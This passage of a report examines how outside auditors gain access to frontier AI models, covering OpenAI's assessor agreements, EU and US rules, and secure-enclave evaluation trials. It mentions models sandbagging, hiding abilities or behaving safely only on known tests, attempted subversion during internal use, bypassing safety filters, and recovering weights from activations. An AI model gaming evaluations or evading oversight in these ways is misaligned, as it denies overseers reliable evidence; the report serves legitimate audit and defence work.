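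Apollo can publish what OpenAI's staff say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor stopped working for a week, Apollo might be able to confirm this from the monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

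The rule has some merit, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it protects the company most when only staff know about a problem and there is no record of it. NPR also reported that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with bad news might reasonably decide to keep quiet.

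Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, employees help outsiders see what they are missing. The August investigation supports her, since the investigators learned from OpenAI's staff how the company had selected their transcripts.

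OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, though it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

The agreements are still an improvement on the contracts of 2025, which treated their terms as confidential. Assessors can now describe the terms and the limits of their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. That is a fair judgement of the published terms, under which management chooses the staff assessors may talk to and assessors cannot read the company's messages. Employees do not usually work under such restrictions.

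### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disagreeing about what they had agreed to. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had written on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training".

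Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, arguing in a memo that OpenAI was offering less access than it had announced, and too little to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test.

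Meinke and Chen may be describing different things. Apollo was to work in two stages, and OpenAI's announcement listed materials only for the first, so Chen could be right that this was just the initial access. Meinke was complaining about the full scope. But Apollo intended to test four claims, including that models had not attempted subversion during internal use and that strong tests did not provoke it. Apollo could hardly settle either claim with records from part of one model's training.

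The agreement's wording made a dispute like this likely. OpenAI promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data, but these words do not settle who selects the models or which data is relevant. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo therefore knew it was accepting a compromise, and it complained that OpenAI then limited its access further.

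The right to describe limits proved useful here. Under the 2025 terms, Apollo might have needed OpenAI's approval to say any of this. Instead, the public learned about the problem within weeks, while the two sides still had time to settle it.

### How this compares with Microsoft's terms

Microsoft's restrictive 1997 licence and the request schemes that followed also let outsiders see technical information on the owner's terms. Microsoft decided who qualified and for what purpose, much as OpenAI now chooses its assessors, approves their staff and sets the subjects they assess. Microsoft later withdrew its published specification, and AI companies have not promised to keep auditors indefinitely. Access under a six-week pilot ends without any decision to withdraw it.

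The comparison is weaker when the outsider rejects the terms. A programmer who disliked Microsoft's conditions could go back to comparing saved files and release the resulting software without asking anyone. An assessor who turns down OpenAI's conditions has only the public version of the model to work with. That gives the AI developer a much stronger negotiating position than Microsoft had over .doc.

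In the European dispute over Microsoft's server protocols, a regulator also had a trustee to test what the company supplied and could fine the company if the material was inadequate. Apollo has no such backing. It can complain publicly or leave, and if it leaves, the public won't learn what the assessment would have found.

### Europe's AI Act and Code of Practice

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For the most powerful models, this documentation includes the results of the developer's own evaluations.

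Article 92 allows the Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a model if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate serious risks at the European level. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights. The Commission could perhaps argue that running tests on the weights inside a developer's systems is an appropriate technical means, but a developer could contest this. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

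The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 gives it the kind of explicit legal basis it lacked when a court struck down part of its arrangement for the trustee in the Microsoft case. But an organisation such as Apollo cannot use Article 92 on its own initiative. The experts work for the Commission, and confidentiality rules limit what they can tell anyone else.

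The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It is unclear how far this would exempt a model that a company uses heavily but never sells. Apollo and METR are especially interested in such models, so a contract may give an auditor more access to them than the law gives a regulator.

Developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories are supposed to have independent outsiders evaluate models that pose serious risks, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. After release, they are also supposed to give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought.

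These provisions mostly concern what a model writes. For deeper access, an evaluator has to rely on the Code's general standard of "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't specify what this means in practice. A company could consider an API appropriate, while an auditor looking for signs of hidden test awareness might need activations, and neither position would clearly conflict with the Code.

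### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026 but gives outside auditors no right of access. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer could comply by reporting that it had involved none. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

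California's government receives more information than auditors do. Developers have to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which can include a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

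Auditors' contracts could also borrow SB 53's rule on redactions. A developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic gave a reason for its redactions to METR's November report, but a duty to keep the unredacted information would make it easier for a court or regulator to check that reason later.

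Companies are already using the Act to structure their documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its published framework under California's law and also covers its obligations under the European Code of Practice. It explains how OpenAI assesses risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Readers can learn from it what OpenAI intends to do, but they would need an auditor to find out whether OpenAI does it.

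New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it mainly gives information to the public and the state, and leaves auditors to negotiate their access.

Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies joined a voluntary White House accord in September. As Anthropic describes it, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and they have until 31 December to hire them. A company could hire an auditor by the deadline and then negotiate over access for months, as OpenAI and Apollo are doing.

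OpenAI presents its four agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He was more troubled that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge. If a limited pilot is enough to satisfy the accord, the other companies have little reason to offer their auditors access closer to an employee's.

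## Ways to let auditors inspect a model without giving them a copy

Microsoft published the .doc specification without giving anyone a copy of Word, so rivals still had to write their own word processors and Microsoft could keep selling Word. An AI developer that gave an auditor its model's weights would be handing over the product itself. Anyone who obtained the file could run the model without paying to train it, and the developer could never be sure it had recovered every copy.

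### The case for guarding the weights

A developer keeps some control over a closed model after release. It can filter requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and fix safeguards that fail. It can do none of this for a stolen copy running on someone else's computers, and whoever has the copy could train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

Hurel and colleagues list seven risks of outside access: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, compromised login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. The attackers they consider include states and criminals seeking money. They based their severity ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so the ratings reflect informed judgement more than a count of incidents.

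Some of these risks arise even if the auditor never holds a copy. Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who can fine-tune a model and study its safety filters would learn how to get around them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. A dishonest auditor could also seek help with a cyberattack from a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

There is little public evidence that auditors leak weights, and Charnock and colleagues consider such leaks unlikely. The nearest precedent involves researchers. Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA models with approved applicants in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a copy online. Vetting recipients offers little protection once many people have copies, because any one of them could leak the weights, carelessly or on purpose. Meta released the next version's weights openly that July,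 so it evidently considered the risk from models of that ability acceptable. It might not accept the risk from a much more capable model.

Auditors are also only one possible source of a leak. According to *CloakLM* (2026), developers often keep weights for long periods on chips in other companies' data centres. Someone with physical access could attach a device that records the data passing between components, then reconstruct the model from that data. Auditor access should be judged by how much it adds to this existing risk, and an auditor who works on the developer's own machines adds far less than one who takes a copy away.

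Openly released models weaken part of the security case, because a stolen model gives an attacker little new if a free one can do the same things. But the case still holds for anything the closed model does better, and a theft would hurt the developer commercially even if nobody misused the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. Even if that is right, developers could allow more access without publishing the weights.

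### Rooms on the developer's premises

The least technical option is to bring the auditor to the model. Suppose an auditor wants to read an internal test report. The company screens the auditor, escorts them to a document room, and provides a temporary account that opens only the relevant files and expires automatically. A log records every file opened, and the auditor leaves without a copy. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such measures.

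Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The mistakes GPT-5.6 Sol made in the Hugging Face investigation suggest that auditors should still be able to check some of the originals.

This arrangement especially suits internal evaluation data, because an auditor who finds something odd in a report can ask staff about it and request another file. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. By October 2026, METR staff had desks at Anthropic, so at least one company has found it feasible.

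Supervised rooms take a lot of staff time, though Charnock and colleagues think a dedicated liaison and standard terms would reduce it. The developer also keeps control of the computers, so it can see which tests the auditor runs, and the auditor has to trust that the computers are running the right model.

### Interfaces that return more than text

An auditor can instead work remotely, through an interface that returns more than the public one does. The weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor sends a prompt and asks for, say, the activations at layer 40. As the model runs, a small piece of software called a hook copies the numbers that layer produces, and the server returns them with the answer.

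To steer the model, the auditor also sends a list of numbers that the hook adds to the activations, and sees how the answer changes. Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to do this.

Tools for this already work on very large open models. *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, ran an evaluation on models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and each run took about two to six minutes. The tool reads and alters only the residual stream, the main channel carrying information from one layer to the next, so it supports only some of the techniques researchers use.

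Activations can reveal more about the weights than one might expect. In the small example used earlier to explain Carlini and colleagues' attack, prompts A and B had the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the third word scored 3 and 4. Someone who saw only the scores could not determine the last layer exactly. An auditor who also saw the hidden vectors could call the two unknown weights for that word *x* and *y*, and solve:

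*x* + 2*y* = 3

3*x* + *y* = 4

The answer is *x* = 1 and *y* = 1, which matches the rule *a* + *b* the developer built. With a hidden size of 4,096, the auditor would need at least 4,096 varied prompts, which is not many. A developer could prevent this by never returning the final hidden vectors together with the full set of logits. The developer could also return only a summary, such as the output of a probe the auditor supplied.

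Limiting how much data an audit can release also helps. A model with 744 billion parameters takes up about 744 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so a 10-megabyte limit would leave room for only about a thousandth of 1% of the weights. Releasing raw activations requires a far higher limit. One layer's activations for a million tokens, at 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, take up about 8 gigabytes.

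### Why auditors hide their tests

Auditors also have tests to keep secret. When they test a model through an ordinary interface, the developer can read every question. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knows the tests could train a model to hide its abilities on them or to behave safely only on them.

Test questions can also end up in a later model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to log the questions, but the auditor cannot easily check that they keep the promise. Open-weight models avoid this problem because the auditor can download the weights and run the tests in private.

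If an auditor keeps its test questions secret, the developer cannot point out badly written ones, learn much from a failure, or tell whether the auditor is misusing the model. Readers of the audit cannot judge the quality of the test either. The auditor could partly address these problems by publishing some of the questions after each audit and keeping the rest for the next one.

### How a secure enclave works

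A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign statements. The manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip also creates a temporary key each time the enclave starts and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory.

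The signed statements make an enclave useful to an auditor. As each layer of software loads, the computer calculates its hash, a short value that changes if even one byte of the software changes. The chip then signs the list of hashes, a process called attestation. If the software's source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, an auditor can build the program independently, calculate the hashes and compare them with the signed list.

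Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a closed model gives useful answers to 500 secret questions about dangerous pathogens. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the audit would run roughly as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on the test and decide who will receive the result. In this case, only the number of useful answers will leave the enclave.
2. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. This gives that side only one special power, which is to switch the enclave off.
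3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed list of its software. The auditor includes a new random number in the request and checks that it appears in the reply, so nobody can pass off an old list as current. Neither side sends anything confidential until the hashes match.
4. The developer can supply a mock model, which the auditor uses to debug the scoring program.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the auditor uploads the questions and the scoring program. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
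6. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out confidential passages, provided that software confirms they use only operations from an approved list. Adding two matrices could be on the list, since it cannot send data anywhere.
7. Both sides approve the code. The enclave runs the model on the questions, scores the answers and releases a result such as "37 out of 500". When it shuts down, the key to its memory disappears.

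The approved list prevents hidden code from opening its own outside connection, but the agreed result could still contain secrets. A long text file could include pieces of the weights or the auditor's questions, while a number between 0 and 500 can hold very little information. The parties therefore need to agree on the size and form of the result as well as the code.

Both sides also have to trust the manufacturer, because the lowest layers of software on the chip are secret and neither side can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that the protection fails only if the cloud provider and the manufacturer work together against the user, or if the chip's secrets leak. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), however, finds a trend towards enclaves that run fast but give up resistance to physical attacks. CloakLM adds that the processors' high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights while the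 model runs, is unencrypted and relies on access controls.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

The procedure above gives the auditor only a score. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that also lets auditors study the model's internal calculations. A standard interface would return useful signals without exposing the raw weights, and separate controls would limit what leaves the enclave. According to the proposal, the enclave technology is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

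Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has developed a similar design using enclaves from the company Tinfoil. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on Tinfoil's website, describes the design. An auditor could capture activations, steer the model, calculate gradients and see which groups of neurons handle each token. The list does not include fine-tuning, which worked best against sandbagging.

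### What has been tried, and what it cost

Three trials show how far enclaves have come:

| Trial | Model | What the test used | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2, a small public model | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Under two hours once everything was in place |
| Pour Demain, reported June 2026 | GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters | Hooks that read activations | The enclave added 33% to the running time |
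| Google DeepMind and partners, August 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model | Secret prompts and the model's answers | Under 5% extra computing, citing earlier figures from NVIDIA |

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, took part in the 2024 trial. According to its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the trial as a success because each side got the information it needed and could approve or refuse every calculation. But neither side had anything secret to protect, so the trial did not show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model.

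*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google was the first company to allow a double-blind evaluation of its model. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested the model on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, using reserved prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

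The pilot fell short of the full procedure in several ways. AVERI accepted that some code would remain uninspected, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite depends on Google's own software and replacing all of it with public code would have taken too much work. Outsiders could not reproduce each build of the enclave's operating system exactly. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

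That last point matters because Google owned both the model and the computers it was tested on. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the owner of the computers, and AVERI was using one in Google's cloud to hide its prompts from Google. There is no sign that Google tried to read them, but an independent cloud provider and an independent verifier would have made the arrangement more convincing. Trask and colleagues describe how the test ran but not how the model scored, so the pilot gives the public evidence about the method but not about Gemini's safety.

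The model was also fairly small. It ran on one H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. In May, Hurel and colleagues had already named Gemini 3.1 Pro as an example of a frontier model. The larger test, on GLM-5.1, used eight processors, but the model was open, so again no secret was at risk. In April, The Open-Weight Paradox described enclaves as practical only for smaller models, because most enclaves ran on ordinary processors. The GLM-5.1 test suggests that enclaves are now practical for larger models too, at least those that fit on a single group of chips.

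How much an enclave slows a model depends heavily on what the auditor wants to see. For GLM-5.1, McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave added 6.7% to the time for ordinary use and 33.4% with the hooks attached. A processor normally replays a recorded sequence of operations for each token, but the hooks do not work during a replay. The computer therefore has to issue every operation separately, and each exchange between its main processor and the AI chips is encrypted.

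These percentages leave out the slowdown from the hooks themselves. In one set of timings from McCann-Sayles and Verma, apparently for a different model, the task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with hooks but no enclave, and 2.168 seconds with both. Reading activations inside an enclave therefore took nearly five times as long as ordinary use, and most of the delay came from the hooks. The researchers expect better software to remove some of it.

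The cost of computing may not be the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the calculations, and Charnock and colleagues note that current enclaves require all parties to be online at once. But companies have their own reasons to invest in enclaves. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, for example, have studied how enclaves could protect both Anthropic's model weights and its customers' data.

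The largest closed models would need enclaves that cover many machines, which Trask and colleagues describe as future work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that a trusted report from one chip may give an auditor too little information when a model uses many chips. One unprotected component can also expose the whole system, according to CloakLM. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has concluded that this kind of computing cannot secure an entire system on its own.

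A European trial may come next. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026) announced that a pilot would be proposed at an event in Brussels on 16 November, with European Commission staff on the panel. A trial that used activation hooks on a company's best closed model would answer questions that the earlier trials left open.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

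Auditors and companies also need a short way to say how much access an audit involved. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, and Hurel and colleagues fill in some of the details:

| Level | What the auditor gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and basic documentation | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Log-probabilities, selected activations, fine-tuning, system prompts and internal evaluation results | A model with a significant jump in capability |
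| AL3 | Weights, all activations, gradients, training data and full development records | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the audit's result |

Charnock and colleagues match these access levels to phrases in the European Code of Practice, with AL1 as "best practice", AL2 as "the state of the art" and AL3 as "more innovative" processes. A company could therefore describe its access as best practice while offering the lowest level. They treat the time available separately, and it can range from none before release to more than 20 working days. An auditor with AL3 access for three days might learn less than one with AL2 access for a month.

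The Gemini pilot gave auditors roughly AL1 access, with much stronger protection for their tests. The Pour Demain design would provide much of AL2 and a little of AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 could suit more cases if privacy tools can support white-box methods. A supervised room could provide almost any level, depending on what the company put in it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale for how far people can rely on an audit's conclusions. Level AAL-1 is about the best that auditors had achieved as of January 2026. At this level, the auditor examines a particular system over a limited period and relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI.

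At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level soon. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, such an audit could reveal negligence, selective reporting of results, or behaviour that doesn't match the company's stated policies. At AAL-4 auditors would monitor a company continuously and could rule out any serious deception. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

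Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. An auditor could have all of a model's weights and still not know whether the company was using a more dangerous model internally. An enclave can prove that a particular program produced a particular score, but not that the company supplied all the relevant transcripts. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outsiders discovered how much was missing by comparing two sets of records and talking to staff, work that an enclave would not have replaced.

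### Whether the audited model is the deployed one

A Word user had the program on disk, and it stayed the same until someone installed an update. A company can replace a hosted AI model overnight without telling its customers, so an audit could be accurate about the model the auditor saw and misleading about the one people use, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry that would let customers check whether the model they are using is the one that was audited. The enclave that runs an audit would publish a signed record of the result and the model that produced it. If the public service also ran in enclaves, it could send each customer a signed hash of its weights, and the customer's software could check the registry for that hash before asking a question. In a prototype on Amazon's cloud, running tests in an enclave cost 2.2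 times as much as running them on an ordinary processor. Enclaves on AI chips have since become much cheaper to use, but the developer would have to run its entire service in them, not just one audit.

A matching hash would be strong evidence that the weights are the same, but a different hash wouldn't show how much they had changed, because changing one weight or storing the numbers less precisely to save memory produces an unrelated hash. The record would also have to cover the system prompt, the safety filters and the tools the model can use, because the same weights can behave quite differently when these change.

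Spot checks would be cheaper than running everything in an enclave. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system in which the model runs on ordinary hardware and an enclave on the provider's side repeats randomly chosen parts of the calculation. If the provider had substituted another model for 5% of the answers, checking 100 random answers would catch at least one substitution with a probability of:

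1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

If the company had substituted only one answer in 1,000, the probability of catching it would fall to about 10%. Spot checks therefore work well for detecting routine use of a cheaper model, but they would usually miss a rare substitution.

More simply, an auditor inside the company could calculate the hash of the model under test and compare it with the company's records of what its servers loaded. This needs no special hardware, but it depends on the records being accurate. An outsider could also periodically repeat some of the audit's questions on the public service. A large change in the answers would show up, though a change that affected only unusual prompts probably would not.

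Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make parts of an audit misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.
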